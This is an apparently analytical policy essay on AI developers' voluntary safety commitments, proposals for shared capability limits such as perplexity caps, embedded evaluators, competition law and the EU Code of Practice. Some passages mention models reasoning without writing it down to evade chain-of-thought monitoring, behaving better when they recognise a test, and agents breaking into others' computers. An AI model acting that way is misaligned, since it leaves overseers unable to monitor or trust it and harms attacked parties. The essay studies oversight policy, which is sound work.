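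The dispute did hurt OpenAI's reputation somewhat. Within hours of the report, the company's chief scientist had disclosed a fact about the architecture that it would normally keep private. Publishing the monitorability results, as the 2025 paper had asked, also hurt the company because they gave critics their best evidence. Outside disapproval can therefore lead a developer to disclose information, even if it didn't change the model.

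OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it would not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was. If it had given a number, rivals would have known how much restraint to match, and everyone else would have known when OpenAI had to stop. Without one, OpenAI can release a model that is harder to monitor than Astra and still say it has kept this commitment.

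## Voluntary commitments and how far they were kept

OpenAI risks very little by promising not to pass a limit it hasn't specified, because nobody outside the company could tell if it broke the promise. In the inequality for a single developer, b + F > s × c, a voluntary promise works mostly by raising F, the expected penalty for dropping oversight. A company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff and goodwill in government, but only if people notice.

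Four features give a company more to lose by breaking a promise. A specific action and a date let outsiders recognise a breach, and an outside check makes them more likely to hear of it. If exposure would lose a company 50 points of market share and the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss, F, is 5 points. A check that raises the chance to 50% raises F to 25 points. The promise also should not let the company out if rivals defect, since that is when it has the most to lose by keeping the promise.

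In the two-firm example, an expected penalty of 5 points leads each firm to keep the oversight feature whatever its rival does. With such an exit, the penalty disappears once the rival has dropped the feature. A firm whose rival drops it then gets 50 by dropping it too and 46 by keeping it, so it drops it. If the rival keeps the feature, the firm still does better by keeping it (56 against 55). Each firm therefore matches the other, and they could settle on either keeping the feature or dropping it. A company might still reasonably insist on the exit, because without one it could lose a tenth of the market to a rival that promised nothing.

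### The White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The commitments had no deadlines, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

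Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

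The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero on it, and none got full marks. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but many companies got those points automatically because they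 made no audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 84%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. This greatly limits what a zero shows about weight security, where a company might sensibly keep its defences secret. It is a much smaller problem for rewards, because outsiders won't send reports in response to a reward they haven't heard of. The eight companies that scored zero for rewards probably had no such scheme for their AI systems, or had one too little known to be useful.

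High scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI might have done all 25 of the things it got points for without promising anything, and the study has no comparison group to test this. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. The scores do suggest that companies did best where keeping a promise was also good marketing. Readable reasoning has more in common with weight security, since most customers never look at it.

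The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had stricter terms. Sixteen companies signed them at an international AI summit, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks, and each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

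Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signers had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. The four without conditions for halting development were from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. So only eight of the 20 companies had written down when they would stop developing a model, the most expensive step they had all agreed to take.

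The date helped outsiders hold companies to their commitments. xAI brought only a draft to the Paris summit and said it would publish a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that xAI had missed that deadline, and xAI published the final version in August. Outsiders could not have checked most of the White House commitments in this way. But each company still chose its own thresholds, and no outside body had to approve them, so a company could comply in full by choosing thresholds it never expected to reach.

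### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In its best-known promise, the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn reported in Fortune that month that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using the promised amount. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work into its wider research.

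OpenAI very probably fell short of its promise while the team existed, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether they were right. But Leike complained of the same shortage under his own name, and if OpenAI had kept the promise, it could have refuted the report by publishing a single figure.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a fifth of what the company had at the end of 2023 would have been about 1.3% (20% ÷ 16) of what it had two years later. "Secured" may have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share somewhat larger. The pledge was demanding mainly in its first year, when chips were scarce,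 and OpenAI reportedly failed to keep it then.

By 2026 OpenAI was probably using more computing power on monitoring than the pledge would have required. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, so covering even a fifth of everything OpenAI runs would add 4% to the company's total. Running monitors on today's models is different from research on aligning much smarter ones, so this doesn't make up for the broken promise. It does show that OpenAI was able to find chips for monitoring after an accident, although it reportedly hadn't found them to keep its pledge. Computing power set aside as a share of current use also grows with the company, whereas a share of a past total soon becomes trivial.

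### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have comparable ones. Under the framework, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. But if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

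OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release raises the danger to everyone and leaves OpenAI's safeguards less to prevent. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, refusing the same request in ChatGPT stops fewer attacks. This is a fair argument about misuse but a much weaker one about oversight of the model itself, because a rival's badly monitored agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less likely to break into someone's computers. The framework covers both dangers, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them.

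*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. It noted that critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards for the same reason. A week earlier, 12 former employees had argued in a court filing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

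The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival partly addresses this criticism. If every developer had the same clause and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But if one developer has promised nothing, all the others may lower their safeguards to just above its level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk would rise meaningfully. Five companies in turn could each conclude in good faith that one more poorly guarded model would make little difference.

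Anthropic had a similar escape clause before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said in a footnote that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 likewise warned that the company's adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

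Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 its policy had required it to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. The revised policy no longer committed Anthropic to do this unilaterally, and it separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

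According to the policy's introduction, if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He feared that without fixed thresholds to trigger a halt, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

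Anthropic's reason is serious. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, too, a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. But if three companies are roughly level, each can honestly say that it isn't ahead, and none of them would have to stop. Leads were short in Demirer and colleagues' data, so this could easily be the normal situation. Anthropic also rewrote its promise as it became harder to keep, which is what its critics most feared from a voluntary policy. Any of these companies can do the same, whether or not its policy contains an exit. Anthropic at least announced and explained the change, and it added regular public reports on the risks of its models, some of which outsiders would review.

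These clauses alone do not explain what either company did in 2026. Two months after weakening its policy, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra under the strict part of its framework, though Anthropic did not pause. A gap in OpenAI's rules also became clear that month. The framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI would both write the standard and decide whether it had met it. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still promising a revision in its August 2026 post on pacing development, written after Astra's test results.

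### Promises about readable reasoning

Most of these commitments deal with dangerous capabilities, and a developer could keep every one of them while its models' reasoning became unreadable. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of January 2026 is the closest thing to a shared industry position on readable reasoning. It recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and avoid training the chain of thought to look nice. It also recommends that they prefer, "all else equal", designs that have to write out long reasoning, at least until methods for examining a model's internal activity provide as much insight.

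The promise to choose the more readable design, "all else equal", requires little sacrifice. If two designs are equally fast, cheap and accurate, a developer loses nothing by choosing the readable one. If the less readable design is cheaper, the condition isn't met, and the developer may choose either.

OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, released Astra seven months later. The release did not clearly go against the brief. According to Pachocki, who had also co-written the 2025 warning about such designs, Astra is shallow enough that it still has to write out long reasoning. OpenAI also followed the recommendation to publish results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 25 pages on monitorability, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

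OpenAI could fairly easily have put a number on the card's promise not to accept losses of monitoring "beyond a limit". It already scores monitorability from 0 to 1 and has published many of its tests, so it could have promised, for example, not to release a model that scores below 0.6 on a named set of them. An outside institute could then check each new model before release, though it would need OpenAI's cooperation because the company hides the full chain of thought from customers. The Forum's brief deliberately doesn't recommend publishing the chain of thought, so that developers aren't tempted to clean it up for readers.

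OpenAI may have avoided setting a number because it expects to miss any number it chose today. In their November study, Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, but predict that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. They add that a monitor can also use a model's actions or internal activity. A sensible limit might therefore cover all the monitoring together, so that OpenAI could replace one method with another.

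The guidelines for safety cases that OpenAI published in September 2026 are much more specific than its promise about monitorability. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the team that writes the safety case must look for flaws in it and estimate the risk separately in a "dissent report", and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run.

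Giving each reviewer a veto considerably raises the chance of stopping a run that should not go ahead. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of objecting to such a run. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If stopping the run took a majority, the chance would be only 22%. In practice their judgments are far from independent, because all three work for the same company and know how much a delay would hurt it.

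Other parts of the guidelines don't rely on anyone's courage. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI must keep records that nobody can alter and give auditors enough access to check the safety argument. The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case, and this counts towards that leader's performance review. After a serious incident, OpenAI must tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish what it found.

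These requirements would have addressed several failures from the summer, such as the late warning to the companies attacked by OpenAI's agents. They have no clause that lets OpenAI relax them because of what a rival does. But OpenAI described them as early guidelines that it was still putting into practice and expected to change within weeks. The guidelines also don't mention any duty to publish the safety cases or dissent reports themselves. Outsiders can't tell how much of the process OpenAI went through before it restarted frontier training on October 1.

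### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed a joint declaration at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Canadian prime minister's office listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signers, which may explain the extra governments.

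Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. xAI is not listed as either a signer or a non-signer. A signer that gave up real performance to comply with the declaration would therefore still face several large competitors that had not signed it.

The declaration's most concrete promise is that developers will build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that thinks its present arrangements are good enough doesn't have to change them. Developers only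 "recognize the importance" of good governance on real-time monitoring and protection for internal researchers. The declaration doesn't mention readable reasoning.

The table compares the Paris Call with the earlier commitments on the four features. In the last column, "yes" means only that the text has no clause that allows withdrawal because of a rival's behaviour.

| Commitment | Specific action | Date | Outside check | Holds if rivals defect |
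|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | In part | None | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's superalignment pledge, 2023 | Yes, but with no method of counting | July 2027 | None | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, with thresholds each company chose | February 2025 | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Yes | Before release, or during development | When "available and feasible" | No |
| Anthropic's revised policy, 2026 | In part | Regular reports | For some reports | No |
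| Frontier Model Forum brief, 2026 | In part | None | None | No, since other considerations can override it |
| OpenAI's limit on lost monitoring, 2026 | No | None | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, 2026 | Yes | Before each frontier run | Auditors, who may be internal | Yes |
| Paris Call, 2026 | In part | None | "Where appropriate" | Yes |

None of the nine has all four features. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines come closest, but they cover only OpenAI, which wrote them and can change them. A promise that binds several rivals would remove much of the reason for an exit, but the Paris Call sets no common risk limit that could serve as such a promise. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

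Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", but it sets no deadline for any of its commitments, so a company that had met none of them by 2030 could still say it was working on them. The signers agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, and called rapid alert systems essential. They did not commit to a joint mechanism to run these systems, and only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

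## Proposals for shared limits among rival developers

In the two-firm example, a firm that keeps an oversight feature despite the loss in performance gets 56 points if its rival keeps it too, but only 46 if the rival drops it. A conditional agreement is meant to secure the 56-point outcome. Each firm promises to keep the feature as long as the other does, so customers have no better model to switch to, at least among the firms that signed.

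The temptation to cheat remains, because a firm that secretly drops the feature still gets 60. Suppose the rival has a chance d of noticing straight away and responds by dropping the feature as well, which leaves both with 50. Cheating then pays less than keeping the promise when

d > g ÷ (g + 6)

where g is what a cheat gains if nobody notices, and 6 is what it loses if the agreement collapses. With a gain of 4 points, the rival has to catch more than 40% of cheating. With a gain of 14, it has to catch more than 70%.

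An agreement on shared limits needs a way to detect cheating and a response that deters it. It also needs a common measure to establish what counts as cheating, and it must specify the level at which the limit takes effect and the condition that lifts it. In autumn 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published several proposals for such agreements.

### From voluntary slowdowns to common limits

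In his September essay "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, or standards that a developer must meet before it continues. He wanted these bars to be widely required and suggested that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own if it had to, but he didn't think that would be enough.

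Pachocki also described what amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that can improve itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doubted that speeding up research was the right collective choice.

At a staff meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, Siddiqui reported on September 11. That weekend Dario Amodei published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

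Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or cheating from the weak models of the time. They can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give researchers this time without making developers give up their commercial advantage, which is the main attraction of any conditional agreement.

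*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and shouldn't set its pace. His objection is stronger if every developer slows to the same speed, because the leader then keeps its lead. It is weaker if they all stop at the same level, since those behind can keep going until they reach it and the leader gives up the most.

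Altman has also described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

On November 22, Pachocki's "Perplexity and Intelligence" called for common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman backed the essay the same day. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he noted that developers had already agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards, and said he thought perplexity could help.

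Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and said competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. But they also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on the limits.

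Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the post does endorse holding models back. But the limits are supposed to evolve, and they give way once safeguards are "sufficient", so they constrain nobody until someone defines that word.

### Why Pachocki chose perplexity

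A model's perplexity falls as it gets better at predicting text. If it gives three successive correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, and 1/8, its typical probability (the geometric mean) is 1/4 and its perplexity is 4. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.39, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

OpenAI published its own scores for the first time in the November essay. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones. The last column converts them into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text, assuming natural logarithms.

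| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but each fall came with new abilities. Pachocki thinks surprising abilities emerge mainly because models get better at predicting, or equivalently compressing, text. A limit on perplexity could therefore hold back abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It would also work no matter how much of the research AI systems do. A limit on computing power is easier to understand but would miss efficiency improvements, which one METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers a large part of the recent acceleration.

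OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. A limit on perplexity would therefore also help oversight by acting directly on this problem, unlike a limit on, say, hacking ability.

The first limit could take effect soon. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came within about a year. At that pace, OpenAI's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in roughly five months. This is a crude extrapolation from a short burst of progress, but Pachocki plainly considers the matter urgent. He acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

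Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Two leading rivals have thus disclosed commercially useful information to make an agreement easier, which is more than most of the voluntary commitments got them to do. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other frontier labs to publish their loss curves too.

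### Comparing scores, and faking them

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because models predict tokens (words or parts of words) and each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and gets a log-perplexity of 2.77. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and gets 1.39. The second model looks far more advanced, even though both predicted the word equally well.

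Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, on the day the essay appeared, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that doesn't adjust for this would stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that the essay wasn't a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same score. Part of Manheim's complaint was that it is bad manners for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

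A limit on pre-training perplexity would also require all developers to test their models on the same text, because a model scores better on some kinds of writing than on others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The test set would help OpenAI too, which admits that it had little text that its models hadn't trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the company's curve is an artifact of measurement.

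Cheating is a harder problem, because a capability limit gives developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the reverse of an ordinary benchmark. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick at once. Subtler tricks might involve odd training data or a change in what the model is trained to predict, and it could be unclear whether these were cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability came back.

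### Progress that perplexity misses

The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, so it misses capability gained later. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

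Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks that models practice on), and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to the November study, reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought, so a limit on pretraining could weaken the oversight it was meant to protect.

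Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If frontier developers followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take almost two years under a perplexity limit. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers that neatly, and it may overstate the slowdown, because developers under a limit would put far more effort into whatever was not limited.

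Pachocki had pointed out this weakness himself, and he always meant his limits to use "other measurements" as well. Kaplan suggests measuring a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The second measurement is particularly useful here because it would make monitorability part of the limit.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on new capabilities, rather than basing the limit on a model's score. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the logs. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%, leaving 29% for other uses, which could include monitoring. Under such a limit, using chips for monitoring would no longer take them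 away from capabilities research, because the developer couldn't use them for that anyway. Dean and Larsen admit that basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

A limit on a model's score also has a problem that grows with time, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their company couldn't yet use. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and point out that a company that broke the agreement could then very quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. In the two-firm example, g rises the longer the limit lasts, so checks that were good enough in the first month might be too weak by the twelfth. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good on balance, partly because an imperfect standard can be improved once it exists.

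### Evaluators inside the companies

Any of these limits would need someone to check training as it happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company can also use a dangerous model internally for months before release, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behavior, therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

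Embedded evaluators could run a company's new models on a secret test set rather than accept the company's own score. They would also have a fair chance of noticing a secret training run, because a frontier run ties up a huge number of chips and the staff who look after them.

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Apollo's first pilot of such work was with OpenAI, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). The flaw that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring system suggests that outsiders with enough access find things the company has missed.

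Monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating without authorization. Such claims are close to the concrete milestone that Pachocki asked for. A limit that lifted only after outside evaluators confirmed such claims would be much harder to dispute than one that lifted when safeguards were "sufficient".

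The present arrangements are weak because the company invites the evaluators in and can ask them to leave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. For a shared limit, rivals also have to see the findings, because a developer gains no confidence from an audit that only its competitor has read. Apollo's design includes public reports, which would help. So far, though, the companies have agreed only to a check on their safety practices, and nobody has agreed to let evaluators enforce a common limit.

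### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A shared limit is an agreement among rivals to compete less, which competition law exists largely to prevent. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because the law doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. AI developers defending a shared limit would have to make a similar argument. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically covers agreements that limit technical development.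 It allows exceptions, but the developers would have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that the restriction is indispensable.

The parts of the proposals that don't restrain anyone probably carry much less legal risk. Companies in many industries agree on common tests and measurements, so a shared test set for perplexity should be fairly safe. A mutual promise not to train beyond 0.70 is much riskier.

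Developers could try to avoid an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as labs individually adopting the same limits, and a company can generally choose on its own to build a weaker model. But a conditional promise makes each company's restraint depend on the others', and the more openly the companies say so, the more it looks like an agreement that antitrust law forbids. Governments can resolve this by approving the arrangement. For instance, the Defense Production Act lets the US president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, though using it to slow an industry would be unusual.

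### The missing trigger and response

Of the four requirements, the common measure is the furthest along. Verification has begun, but the trigger is still mostly missing. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should sit or when it should start. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not propose that range as the limit.

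It is also unclear when developers could lift a limit. The AI Security Institute finds that models are getting harder to monitor, and Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as perplexity falls. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring might take a year or might never work. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubted that anyone would soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming was safe. Even if every signer kept to a long limit, developers outside the agreement could catch up. In October, the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

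None of the proposals settles what happens to a developer that cheats. Pachocki's essay doesn't name anyone to decide whether a developer has broken the limit, as Larsen and colleagues point out. The obvious response is for the others to resume training, and that threat keeps the two firms in the example within the limit. But Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and Pachocki has said much the same. If they mean it, OpenAI would stay within the limit after a rival broke it, and the rival would lose nothing by cheating. Otherwise, a single breach could lead several companies to apply a year of unused research at once. A penalty from outside the agreement, such as a fine or the loss of government contracts, would punish the cheating developer without restarting the race, but developers can't impose one on each other.

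## Legal requirements and their effect on the decision

Governments can penalize developers for avoiding oversight, which developers can't do to each other. A law imposes the same performance loss from oversight on every company it covers, and companies that don't comply face an expected penalty equal to the fine times the chance of having to pay it.

In the two-firm example, both firms would gain from a law that required them to keep the oversight feature. Each would gain another 4 points by breaking the law while its rival complied, so the law works only if the expected penalty is above 4 points. A company can therefore sincerely lobby for a rule that it would break if it expected to go unpunished.

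### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. These duties don't mention chains of thought. Another part of the Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but that part doesn't apply yet.

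The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how companies can meet the EU AI Act's safety and security requirements. The Code is optional, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

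A company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. The report must cover anything that materially changes the risks or how well safeguards work. The Code's examples include "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" and a new architecture that makes models much more efficient. A looped model that was cheaper to run and whose reasoning was harder to read could fall under both.

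The company must file this report by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days, but only if the company promptly files an interim report that includes these changes, so the company can't use the extension to hide a loss of legibility until after the launch. It must also update the report if its reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold, and it must usually update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

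Constantin noted in September that the Code requires developers to give the AI Office the reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025. These reports are much less useful to rivals than system cards, because developers must publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer that would keep its models readable if its competitors did the same cannot learn from a confidential report whether they are doing so.

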